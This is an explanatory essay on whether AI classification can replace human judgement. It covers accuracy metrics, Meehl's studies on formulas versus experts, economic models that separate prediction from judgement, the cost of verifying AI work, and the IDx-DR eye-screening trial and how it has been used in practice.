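# Whether AI can replace human judgement: classification accuracy and the ethical content of decisions

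## What classification accuracy measures, and what else a decision does

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or beat trained people at many classification tasks. Classification means assigning a case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", or "likely to reoffend" and "unlikely to reoffend". Hospitals, courts, child protection agencies, health insurers and social media companies classify large numbers of cases, and software can now do some of this work. Whether it can replace human judgement depends partly on its accuracy and partly on what else people were doing when they classified.

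Software can check a photograph of the back of a patient's eye for disease. It can also determine whether a child protection agency investigates a family after someone phones about them. If the eye software is right as often as an eye doctor, there is little reason to make the patient wait for the doctor. But many people would still object to using the child protection software even if it were right as often as a caseworker, and they wouldn't obviously be confused.

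A diagnosis from an eye photograph is right if it correctly says whether the disease is present, and a closer examination can usually settle that. A decision to investigate a family could be "right" because someone was harming a child when the call came in, because someone would have done so later, or because the agency ought to have investigated. The last of these is not a prediction. Prediction is using the information one has to estimate information one lacks, and classification is one form of it. Judgement is deciding what the possible outcomes are worth and what a rule or duty requires in a particular case. Economists have a formal model of this distinction. The normative content of a task is the part that depends on what ought to be done and that facts alone can't settle. Deciding whether to investigate a family has a lot of normative content, while reading the photograph has very little.

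In decision support, software gives a score, label or draft to a person who formally makes the decision. American courts use risk scores this way. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on those scores, separates three easily confused questions: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how it affects judges' decisions. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. For example, a tool may predict better than judges but have no effect on their decisions because they ignore it.

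### Accuracy, base rates and AUC

People judge whether a classification is right by checking it against a reference standard, such as a biopsy or the verdict of a panel. A false positive is a case wrongly put in the class, and a false negative is a case wrongly left out of it. Accuracy is the share of cases classified correctly, so a false positive lowers it as much as a false negative.

Suppose 5 in 100 people who leave jail go on to reoffend. A program that outputs "no" for everyone is 95% accurate and completely useless. Now compare it, over 1,000 people, with a program that makes some effort:

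| | Outputs "no" for everyone | Flags 140 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffenders flagged | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False negatives | 50 | 10 |
| False positives | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89% |

The second program has the lower accuracy, yet anyone who wanted warning of reoffending would choose it. But 100 of its 140 flags are for people who would not have reoffended. That may be acceptable if a flag means a phone call from a probation officer, but perhaps not if it means being locked up. We can't settle this from the table, which gives the number of errors but not how much each one matters.

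Most systems produce a score rather than a yes or no, and somebody then picks the threshold above which a case counts as belonging to the class. Lowering the threshold catches more reoffenders but also flags more people who would not reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that where to set it is a normative choice.

Researchers often evaluate a tool's scores without choosing a threshold, using the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial risk tools, so even at the top of that range, a tool ranks about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. AUC measures only ranking. A tool with a respectable AUC could assign a 10% risk to a group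 in which 30% reoffend, and very few validation studies check for that.

### What "as accurate as a human" means

The phrase means different things under different reference standards.

In the easiest case, the standard for accuracy is a fact that someone finds out later. A doctor and a piece of software each give a diagnosis before the biopsy result comes back, and the results show who was right more often. "As accurate as a human" then means roughly that the software is right as often as the doctor. Because neither of them sets the standard, the software can turn out to be better than every doctor in the comparison.

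Accuracy is harder to measure when the decision can itself prevent the event or hide it. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that defendant would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Released defendants with the same record may not be comparable, because the judge may have jailed this one for a reason that isn't in the record. Even when outcomes are observed, studies usually count re-arrests or new convictions as a stand-in for crime. Many crimes go unreported, and the number that police record depends partly on how many police there are. For this reason Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that predict whether a defendant turns up in court.

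The same difficulty is worse in the family's case. An investigation might stop the harm, which would make a correct decision to investigate look like a false alarm. It might also uncover the kind of harm that goes unnoticed in families nobody has reported. Under this sort of standard, "as accurate as a human" means as accurate on the cases that past human decisions made observable, plus an assumption about all the others.

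Many other tasks, such as judging whether a post broke the rule against harassment or whether a court decided an appeal correctly, have no later fact to check against, so the reference standard is other people's opinion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk scores as their subject partly because the legal correctness of an opinion is hard to measure. For these tasks, "as accurate as a human" means that the software agrees with a panel about as often as one more person would. If the panel is wrong, the software is marked correct for repeating the mistake and incorrect for avoiding it. If the panel splits five to four, a different panel might have reached the opposite answer. High agreement is still worth something because it shows that software can reproduce how those people decide, but it can't show that they decide well.

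### The case for replacement: Meehl, Grove and "Noise"

The argument for leaving predictions to a formula predates most AI technology. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which addressed the narrow question of whether an expert who thinks over the facts about a person predicts better than a formula that combines the same facts mechanically. Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, as quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. Grove and Meehl (1996) explain in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the exception's statistics were inflated and that Meehl should have scored it as a tie.

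These formulas were simple. In a 1928 study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each of 3,000 Illinois parolees one point for every favourable fact out of 21. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Grove and Meehl report that prison psychiatrists, who also made forecasts, were slightly better than Burgess's score at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and that they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

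Another early study, from 1943, compared college counsellors with an equation at predicting freshmen's marks. The equation used two inputs, an aptitude test score and high school grades. The counsellors had both numbers, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They were as accurate as the equation for women and less accurate for men. Robyn Dawes later argued, in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, that the weights in such an equation don't have to be good. Equations with equal weights, or with weights picked by intuition, still predict a numerical outcome better than expert intuition does.

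The largest collection of this evidence is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. "Mechanical" prediction means any fixed procedure, from a cut-off on a single test score to a computer program. On the main count, mechanical prediction was clearly more accurate in 46% of the studies, clinicians were clearly more accurate in about 6% (eight studies), and the two were about level in 48%. In an earlier summary of the same project, "clearly" meant a gap about as large as 60% correct against 50%. Other ways of counting raise the clinicians' share to as much as 16%. The popular claim that formulas beat experts is therefore a bit too strong, though Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count ties in the formula's favour because a formula is generally cheaper.

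The clinicians' experience made no consistent difference, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the result. Clinicians also did relatively worse when the data included an interview, which counts against the view that human insight comes from meeting the person.

Some of the reference standards in these studies were themselves human judgements. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a staff meeting judged whether each patient had improved, and Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's earlier forecasts influenced that judgement. If so, this should have helped the psychiatrists. Yet among patients who went into remission, a 30-item scale had forecast the result correctly for 90% and the psychiatrists for only 52%.

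Experts do poorly partly because they disagree with each other, and with themselves on a different day. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected the evidence in *Noise* (2021), their word for unwanted variation in judgements of the same problem. At one insurance company, underwriters who priced the same fictional customers typically differed by 55%, about five times what they and their executives expected. Two psychiatrists who independently diagnosed 426 hospital patients agreed on the illness only half the time. When 208 judges recommended sentences for 16 fictional cases, they unanimously agreed on imprisonment in only three. In one case, the average recommendation was 1.1 years in prison, and one judge recommended 15.

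A noise study can be done without knowing the right answer, so it is especially useful where the only reference standard is opinion. If two judges give the same offender one year and 15 years, at least one of those sentences is badly wrong, whatever justice requires. A fixed formula eliminates this inconsistency because the same inputs always give the same output, but the output could still be wrong every time.

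Recht argues that formulas do so well because the rules of the contest nearly guarantee it. Meehl considered only questions with a short list of possible answers and data that a machine can read, and he judged both formulas and people by their average score. That average is (1/N) Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ), where pᵢ is the prediction for person i, yᵢ is what happened and S is the score for that pair. If the future resembles the past, the best way to raise average accuracy is to group people with identical records and predict the most common outcome in each group, which can be found by counting.

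Suppose 100 people have the same record and 30 of them will reoffend. Predicting "no" for all of them gets 70 right. An expert who sees the same record and picks out 30 people on a hunch that carries no extra information will get about 58 right. To do better than 70, the expert must know something that isn't in the record. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Someone who sees the broken leg will predict that Friday more accurately than a table based on the professor's past habits.

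Meehl accepted that experts notice exceptional facts, such as a broken leg, but replied that one can check over many cases whether the exceptions they make improve their average accuracy. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had extra information, but it seldom made them more accurate than the formula. That seems a good answer about prediction, and it means that a defence of human decision-makers can't rest on the claim that they generally predict outcomes better. But it doesn't follow that the formula should decide. As *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) notes about medicine, psychologists compared assessments of risk, which isn't enough to show that making doctors follow a guideline gives better treatment than letting them choose.

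### The case against: Weizenbaum

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a therapist, often by turning the user's remarks into questions. He was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The New Republic retells the story in *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*

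Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that what a computer can do and what people ought to give it to do are separate questions. In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, he conceded that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right. But he wrote that they "ought not be given such tasks", because they would reach their answers on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". If he is right, greater accuracy does not answer his objection.

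Weizenbaum's reasons vary in strength. One was that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. That argument lapses if machines improve enough. He gave another in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), which answered a hostile review by McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. He saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but held that a machine must remain alien to some human affairs because it learns about the world through experience unlike a human being's. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and that a machine's patients would come to regard themselves as objects. He presented this last claim as a belief and gave no evidence for it.

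Weizenbaum's earlier argument, from a 1972 article quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), has aged best. He warned that once a computer produces the answer, no human is responsible for it and nobody has a basis for challenging it. Whether this happens depends on how an institution assigns responsibility, not on how clever the machine is. A hospital can name a doctor who answers for the software's readings, though that doctor may not be able to explain a particular reading.

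A follower of Meehl could fairly reply to the line about unacceptable bases that people also decide on such bases. *Noise* reports that French judges were more lenient on a defendant's birthday, and that college admissions officers gave more weight to applicants' academic strengths on cloudy days. This reply raises the standard for human decision-makers, but it leaves open whether anyone should answer for the decision, and to whom.

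### What a decision may do besides sort cases

Making a decision can involve weighing harms. A sentencing judge normally considers just punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime, so two judges with the same forecast of that risk may properly impose different sentences. A caseworker who screens calls likewise weighs the harm of leaving children unprotected against the harm of putting families through a frightening and needless visit.

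A decision can also allow an exception. Some exceptions rest on a fact that changes the forecast, like the broken leg. Others don't change the forecast. A father who missed three appointments because he was caring for his dying mother may be exactly as likely to miss the fourth as forecast, but it could still be wrong to hold the first three against him. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein dislike noise, but they accept that removing all of it would sacrifice flexibility that is sometimes worth keeping.

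A decision-maker also has obligations to the person affected. A parent can ask for reasons, and "your score was above the threshold" is hardly a reason, because it gives her nothing to dispute except the arithmetic. She can ask to be heard before anyone acts against her, and there are reasons to allow this even if interviews do little to improve predictions, as the meta-analysis suggests may be the case. She can also ask who is answerable for the decision. If a caseworker made it, she can complain about that caseworker, appeal to a supervisor, and expect one of them to defend or reverse the decision.

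## An economic model that separates prediction from judgement

Suppose a bank's software estimates a 15% chance that a card payment is fraudulent. Whether the bank should refuse the payment depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If turning away an honest customer costs $10 and letting a fraudulent payment through costs $90, the bank should refuse any payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud, including this one. If turning away an honest customer costs $30, because some customers then switch banks, the threshold rises to 25% and the bank should let the payment through, even though the software is just as accurate as before.

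The example, though not the dollar figures, comes from *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018). The three University of Toronto economists describe recent AI as a fall in the price of prediction. They use "judgement" only for finding out payoffs, meaning what each action would be worth in each possible situation. Their definition leaves out rules and duties.

Cheaper petrol makes a car worth more and a bus pass worth less. The economists conclude that cheaper prediction can likewise raise or lower the value of human judgement, depending on the kind of judgement.

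### A choice between a safe and a risky action

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) presents the simplest version of the model. A safe action yields S whatever happens. A risky action yields R in a good state of the world and r in a bad one, where R > S > r, and each state has a probability of one half.

The paper gives no concrete example, but a couple choosing between a hall and a garden for their wedding can illustrate the model. The hall is worth 10 to them in any weather (S = 10). The garden is worth 14 if the day is dry (R = 14) and nothing if it rains (r = 0). If rain and dry weather are equally likely and they have no forecast, the garden is worth 7 on average, so they book the hall. The model covers only cases like this one, where the safe action is worth more on average without a forecast.

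Prediction reveals the true state with probability e, and otherwise reveals nothing. If the couple learn that the day will be dry, they choose the garden. If they learn that it will rain, or learn nothing, they choose the hall. Their average payoff is

e(½R + ½S) + (1 − e)S,

which is 10 with no forecasting and 12 with perfect forecasting. The whole gain comes from taking the risky action when it is going to pay off.

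Judgement is the ability to notice, before choosing, hidden features the garden may have that change what a dry day there is worth. A hidden benefit adds D and a hidden cost subtracts D. In this example, D is 8, and each arises a quarter of the time, never together. The benefit might be that the bride's late mother planted the garden, which makes a dry day there worth 22. The cost might be that her grandmother's wheelchair can't cross the lawn, which makes it worth 6.

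With no forecast, noticing the wheelchair problem changes nothing, because the couple were going to book the hall anyway. But noticing the hidden benefit raises the garden's average value from 7 to 11, so they book the garden despite the risk of bad weather and gain 1. This happens a quarter of the time, so it adds 0.25 on average.

With a perfect forecast, they already choose the garden on every dry day, so noticing the hidden benefit changes nothing. Noticing the wheelchair now matters, because they then choose the hall on a dry day and get 10 instead of 6. The day is dry and the problem exists an eighth of the time, so the average rises by 0.5, from 12 to 12.5.

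| Chance that the forecast reveals the weather (e) | Average payoff without judgement | Added by spotting hidden benefits | Added by spotting hidden costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ½ | 11 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0.5 |

Agrawal and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever a hidden benefit is large enough to justify the risky action without a forecast, ½(R + D) + ½r > S, and a hidden cost is large enough to rule it out even in the good state, R − D < S. Better prediction then replaces judgement about hidden benefits and raises the value of judgement about hidden costs. This is because judgement has value only when it changes the decision, and prediction changes what people would decide without judgement. As prediction improves, the ability to see why the recommended action would be a mistake in a particular case becomes more useful.

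The model implies that AI makes human judgement more valuable only under certain conditions, although people often summarise this as a general result. For someone equally good at spotting benefits and costs, better prediction raises the total value of judgement only if S − r > 2(R − S), that is, if the possible loss from the risky action is more than twice the possible gain. The couple narrowly meet this condition, since their possible loss is 10 and twice their possible gain is 8. If a dry day in the garden were worth 16 instead of 14, they would not meet it, and perfect forecasting would cut the total value of their judgement from 0.5 to 0.25.

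The model also leaves out bad judgement. In it, people sometimes miss a hidden feature but never imagine one, though the economists acknowledge in their conclusion that real judgement is biased. Suppose the couple have a perfect forecast and catch every real hidden cost, but also imagine a hidden cost in a fifth of the cases that have none. With the numbers above, their judgement then adds nothing, because an unnecessary switch to the hall loses more on average (about 6.7) than a justified one saves (4). Meehl's challenge to experts who override a formula applies here too, since someone has to check whether the exceptions help on average.

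Some of the finer results also depend on how the model is formulated. One example is whether a person with good judgement is better served by software that gives predictions more often or by software whose predictions are more reliable. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, being better at spotting hidden costs can favour frequent predictions over reliable ones. In the companion paper, which treats judgement as thinking that takes time, better judgement makes reliability more important relative to frequency. It would be unwise to design a real system based on either result.

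### Attention and real authority

Most people who supervise software have too many decisions to think hard about each one. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the power to determine what is actually decided. In their account, a subordinate who gathers information can gain real authority because the boss is too busy to check it. Agrawal and colleagues put a machine in the subordinate's place. If nobody looks at a case, the machine's prediction alone determines what happens, so the machine has real authority over that case.

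In the model, a person who monitors more kinds of case becomes worse at spotting hidden costs in any of them. Suppose a wedding planner with perfect forecasts handles equal numbers of small weddings, where D is 8, and large ones, where D is 16. Catching every hidden cost adds an average of 0.5 at a small wedding and 1.5 at a large one. If she watches both kinds and therefore catches only 70% of the hidden costs, she gains an average of 1.4 for each pair of one small and one large wedding. If she watches only the large ones and catches every hidden cost, she gains 1.5. She does better to leave the small weddings to the software, even though her attention would have improved the average small wedding too.

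In general, the machine has real authority below some cut-off value of D, and the human supervisor exercises judgement above it. In cases just below the cut-off, her input would improve the decision, but she rationally withholds it because her attention does more good elsewhere. Someone who audits those cases one at a time will find avoidable mistakes and may wrongly conclude that she is lazy.

In the model, people give up more control as cases become more complex. If high-stakes cases become more common, close attention to them becomes more valuable, so people monitor fewer kinds of case and leave more kinds to the machine. Better prediction can also extend the machine's authority, but the economists prove this only if, roughly, better prediction does not raise the value of human attention in the case at the cut-off. That condition fails with the couple's numbers for someone equally good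 at spotting benefits and costs, so the proof does not show that more accurate software always takes over more decisions.

One weakness of the argument is its assumption that the planner knows in advance which weddings have high stakes. A caseworker with a hundred files may not know which one contains the fact that matters. In practice, software often chooses which cases a person sees. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, an essay prompted by a commercial model built for cheap automated decisions, observes that thresholds and the routing of exceptions can change who really holds decision rights. If the software passes on only low-confidence cases, the supervisor never sees its high-confidence errors.

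Supervisors may also stop trying to inform themselves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a 2020 model by Athey and co-authors in which workers have less reason to gather information when an AI usually makes the decision. An organisation may then do better to leave the decision with people, even if the AI predicts more accurately, because otherwise nobody will find out what the AI doesn't know.

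### Whether only people can supply payoffs

In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues wrote that judgement was "uniquely human" for the moment, because no machine could form the payoffs. They defined judgement as an intervention that nobody can describe, since anything describable could become part of what the machine predicts. This makes it true by definition that machines can't do judgement, so the interesting question is how much of it will stay indescribable.

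In their conclusion, they concede that human judgement may be needed less and less. When a person intervenes because of a hidden cost, the intervention becomes data. If the planner moves enough weddings indoors because a guest uses a wheelchair, the software can learn to stop recommending the lawn, and prediction then replaces judgement at the margin. Companies can also collect such examples deliberately, as they do when they train software on moderators' decisions about which posts break a rule.

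The companion paper suggests which cases this would leave to people. In the most common situations, somebody already knows what to do and can program a machine to do it. Self-driving cars are possible partly because it is fairly easy to state what a car should do once its surroundings are known. In the rarest situations, nobody can predict well enough to do better than a default rule, which a machine can also follow. People keep the cases in between, which are too rare to program but predictable enough to be worth thinking about. The hardest cases therefore don't necessarily go to people, although many institutions promise that they will when they automate the easy ones.

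The economists name three obstacles to machines learning judgement from records. Some events, such as American presidential elections, are too rare. Privacy keeps some information away from machines. And workers who expect the software to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. These obstacles limit the supply of data, but they don't imply that machines are unable in principle to learn judgement. The third may also be weak. Catalini and colleagues argue that experts face a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would gain as a group by withholding their knowledge, but each can earn good money by selling it before a rival does.

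In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, published seven years later, the Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) gave a different reason to expect people to stay involved. They model someone who uses a tool to improve a piece of work in rounds, and they split judgement in two. Opportunity judgement is the ability to see that something could be started or improved. Payoff judgement is the ability to choose the right action once one knows the situation, as a doctor does when choosing a treatment after a diagnosis. Both differ from skill at carrying out the work, for which the tool is a substitute.

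If a worker finds another improvement with probability g in each round, and each improvement is worth M after costs, the whole process is worth gM/(1 − g), ignoring any discount for delay. This is M for a worker with g = 0.5 and 4M for one with g = 0.8, so a tool that adds 1 to M is worth four times as much to the second worker. Opportunity judgement always becomes more valuable when the tool improves. Payoff judgement usually does too, but not if the tool leads people to cut their own effort so much that they succeed less often.

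Full automation is harder in this model because someone has to specify the judgement in advance. The economists assume that a machine working to such a specification misses some of what a person on the spot would notice, and they call this shortfall a flexibility gap. Small gaps compound, so if a machine finds improvements 90% as often as the better worker (g = 0.72), the process is worth about 2.6M instead of 4M. To match the worker, the machine would have to gain over 50% more from each improvement. The economists conclude that better tools can make full automation less attractive, because they raise the value of a person working with the tool but don't change the gap.

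That conclusion depends on the gap staying the same. A new model that helps a designer work faster may also be better at spotting what the design lacks, so the same advance could improve both the designer's work with AI and full automation. The paper's historical evidence is suggestive: AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone switching completely. But the economists acknowledge that almost no studies measure the kinds of judgement separately. The closest they found is an experiment at a university debating competition, where an AI tool made weaker debaters clearer and helped stronger ones with rhetoric and rebuttal.

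### The dispute over whether judgement is still scarce

Catalini and colleagues argue that the flexibility gap is not fixed, because AI agents (systems that plan and act with little instruction) are taking over both kinds of judgement in the bicycle model. They argue that an agent can find opportunities by trying many combinations, and that simulation will soon let it work out which action is best in each situation. On this view, the gap shrinks whenever somebody finds a way to measure another part of the job.

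What remains scarce, in their view, is checking. A manager who can tell good work from bad can check what one agent produces, but not what a hundred agents produce at the same time. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying it:

cost to verify = wage × time until an error shows ÷ the checker's experience.

A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad venture capital investment may show up only after years. More experienced checkers work faster but charge more, so hiring them doesn't always make checking cheaper. When a task is cheap to automate but checking the work costs more than anyone will pay, firms have a reason to use software whose work nobody checks. This is the planner's problem from 2018 on a larger scale. The planner neglects the cases where her attention matters least, but these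 firms neglect the ones that are most expensive to check, which can be the most serious.

One AI could check another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that similar systems share blind spots. There is some evidence for this in a 2026 study by Kohli, cited by Hill, in which nine leading language models acted as judges and together provided about as much information as two independent votes. An institution that uses nine automated reviews for every decision may therefore have much less protection than it thinks.

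The formula for verification works best when errors eventually become visible. People may never find out that an investigation of a family was needless, and checking the decision to investigate means judging the case again. So for decisions with a lot of normative content, the claim that checking is scarce is partly a claim that judgement is scarce. Catalini and colleagues seem to accept something like this, since they list resolving value conflicts among the roles in which people keep an advantage. Their argument is a theory about how agents will develop, and it doesn't measure how much judgement agents have taken over so far.

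*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026), an opinion piece by a computer scientist at the University of Oulu, challenges the model more directly. Lovén argues that when a model ranks job applicants or drafts a legal brief, it produces judgement, or at least something that looks competent, at almost no cost, rather than a raw prediction for a human to judge. This is a problem for courts, journals and licensing bodies, because they produce judgement. Scarcity shifts to evidence that somebody has checked a claim, a record of where it came from, the legitimacy of the institution behind it, and the community's tolerance for delegating its thinking to machines.

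A month later, the same author changed the claim and conceded a good deal. In *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities*, Lovén (2026) says that a "counterfeit" of judgement has become cheap. A model that drafts a peer review is predicting what a competent reviewer would conclude. If so, prediction is still what has become cheap, and the 2018 distinction between prediction and judgement survives.

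Whether a prediction of someone's judgement is as good as the judgement itself depends on whose judgement it is. Software trained on thousands of weddings might predict the couple's choice correctly 95% of the time. When the two differ, the software is wrong, because the payoffs are the couple's and they are the authority on them. Peer reviewers, however, do misread papers, and software that predicts what a competent reviewer would say may well do better than the tired reviewer assigned to the manuscript. "Counterfeit" seems too harsh a word for that prediction, at least where someone can rerun the analysis and find out which was right.

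Where nobody can, the human reviewer may matter mainly because authors and readers accept that this person is entitled to decide, which is roughly what Lovén means by legitimacy. Automated decisions could plausibly use up an institution's legitimacy, but the evidence is thin. Lovén knows of nobody who systematically collects data on how much delegated judgement a scientific community will tolerate.

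Much of this dispute is about which activity to call "judgement". Hill separates four: predicting what is true or likely, evaluating a case against a given criterion, working out which considerations matter, and authorising an organisation to act. One can become cheaper without the others doing so. A firm that used to score proposals on three criteria might now score them on 20, and check every transaction instead of sampling a tenth. Somebody still has to choose the 20 criteria and decide what to do when a proposal does well on 12 of them. Machine evaluation is becoming abundant, but that doesn't settle who should make these decisions.

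### Whose payoffs count

In the 2018 model the payoffs belong to one decision-maker. The economists call it "a single agent model" in the conclusion of the companion paper, and they note in a footnote to *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that the result on attention concerns a setting with no apparent conflicts of interest. This simplification is reasonable for a bank deciding how to treat its own losses, but much less so for a public agency.

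Suppose the bride's parents are paying for the wedding. Like the couple, they value the hall at 10 and a wet garden at 0, but they value a dry garden at only 9 because they dislike wasps. With no forecast, everyone prefers the hall. With a perfect forecast of a dry day, the couple want the garden and the parents still want the hall. Better prediction has exposed a disagreement that was hidden under uncertainty, and improving the forecast further will not resolve it. Adding the payoffs together favours the garden by 23 to 20, but adding them is already a decision to count the parents' wishes exactly as much as the couple's.

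When someone reports a family to a child protection agency, the child, the parents and the agency may value a needless investigation very differently. In the model, a caseworker exercises judgement by discovering what an investigation is worth, but a real caseworker also has to decide whose valuation to use, and her employer can influence that decision by changing what it rewards her for.

Duties also fit the model badly. Suppose the couple promised the grandmother that she would be able to attend. If they treated breaking the promise as a hidden cost of 8, a sufficiently beautiful garden would outweigh it, and many people think a garden's beauty can't justify breaking a promise. An economist could reply that the cost is much larger than 8, but someone would still have to decide how large, and the grandmother might reasonably object to the wedding planner making that decision.

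## Reading medical images: where accuracy can justify replacement

A patient and an eye clinic seldom disagree about what matters in the way the couple and the bride's parents disagreed about the value of a dry day in the garden. The patient and the clinic both want to find disease while it is still treatable and to avoid pointless trips to a specialist. This makes medical screening a good place to look for software that can take over a whole task, and American regulators have allowed software to do so for one eye disease since 2018.

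### Diabetic eye disease and the IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that high blood sugar does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations even if they can see well. Fewer than half follow the recommended schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

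IDx-DR, the program tested, needs two photographs of each eye. It first checks whether the photographs are good enough and prompts the operator to retake them if not. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, then search for signs of diabetic retinopathy, such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another algorithm combines their outputs into a yes or no on whether the patient has more than mild disease.

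The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices in 2017. Staff at the practices, who had never photographed eyes before, took the photographs after four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional images, and three expert readers in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without seeing the program's results. IDx, the program's maker, paid for the trial, but an outside company held the locked software so that IDx couldn't change it during the trial.

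Of the 819 people with usable results from both methods, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with more than mild disease that it flags) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of everyone else that it clears) was 90.7%. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form.

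Both figures beat the targets the researchers had discussed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. Allowing for the margin of error, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 81.8% to 91.2%, so it could be slightly below the target.

The program caught 87% of cases, missing 25 of the 198 people with the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye doctors who examined patients directly caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is loose. The more important comparison is probably with no examination at all. Suppose 100 people have the disease and half of them see an eye doctor. Even a perfect doctor will find only 50 cases. A program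 that catches 87% will find 58 if two-thirds of the 100 have their eyes photographed during a routine appointment.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, the first time it had let an AI system make a diagnostic finding without a clinician interpreting the image. The American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) explains that the clinic is told either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months. A family doctor's assistant can therefore take the photographs and send most patients home with an answer. A specialist still examines everyone with a positive result and decides on treatment. The program replaces the first reading of the image, which is the only reading for people with a negative result.

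### Use and payment since 2018

Three AI systems now have FDA clearance to detect diabetic retinopathy, but American clinics rarely use them. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports that the billing code for an automated exam appeared 3,440 times among 154,136 records of diabetic eye imaging, or about 2%. A cohort study described in Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* found that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had eye imaging of any kind.

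Money explains some of this. Alabama Medicaid's *New Coverage for procedure code 92229* (2025) sets a payment of $28.08 for one automated exam a year. A camera can cost up to $20,000, according to KFF Health News' *As AI Eye Exams Prove Their Worth, Lessons for Future Tech Emerge*. At Alabama's rate, a clinic would need about 710 exams to recover that, before paying for software or staff. A group of Californian clinics in the KFF Health News article performed about that many in a year. Private insurers paid a median of $127.81, while the national Medicare rate was $45.75 in 2023, according to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*. Staff time matters too. Steinzor and Armstrong's *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care* (2026) observes that the clinics with the most patients at risk are often too overwhelmed to take the pictures.

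Payment for medical AI may improve. In July 2026 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, proposed a separate way of paying hospitals for services that depend on algorithms (Ropes & Gray, *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules*, 2026). In November the agency that runs Medicare published a roadmap for clinical AI. *Billing for AI* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) calls the administration's plans its most concrete steps yet towards insurance that covers AI as a form of care, not only as a doctor's tool.

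IDx-DR has also done worse outside its trial. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used it on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. Over a third got no result, because staff couldn't photograph 10.5% of the patients and the program rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. In the American trial 96% got a result, but operators could retake rejected photographs and use eye drops to widen the pupils, and the German team did neither. The patients who got no result were also much older, averaging over 60 compared with 46 for the rest. Sensitivity figures usually leave out patients who got no result, although they still need an examination.

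Among the German patients who got a result, IDx-DR overstated the severity of the disease in 41.0% and understated it in 4.8%. This is less serious than it sounds, because some of the overstatements were probably "none" rated as "mild", and under the American rules both results lead to another screening in a year.

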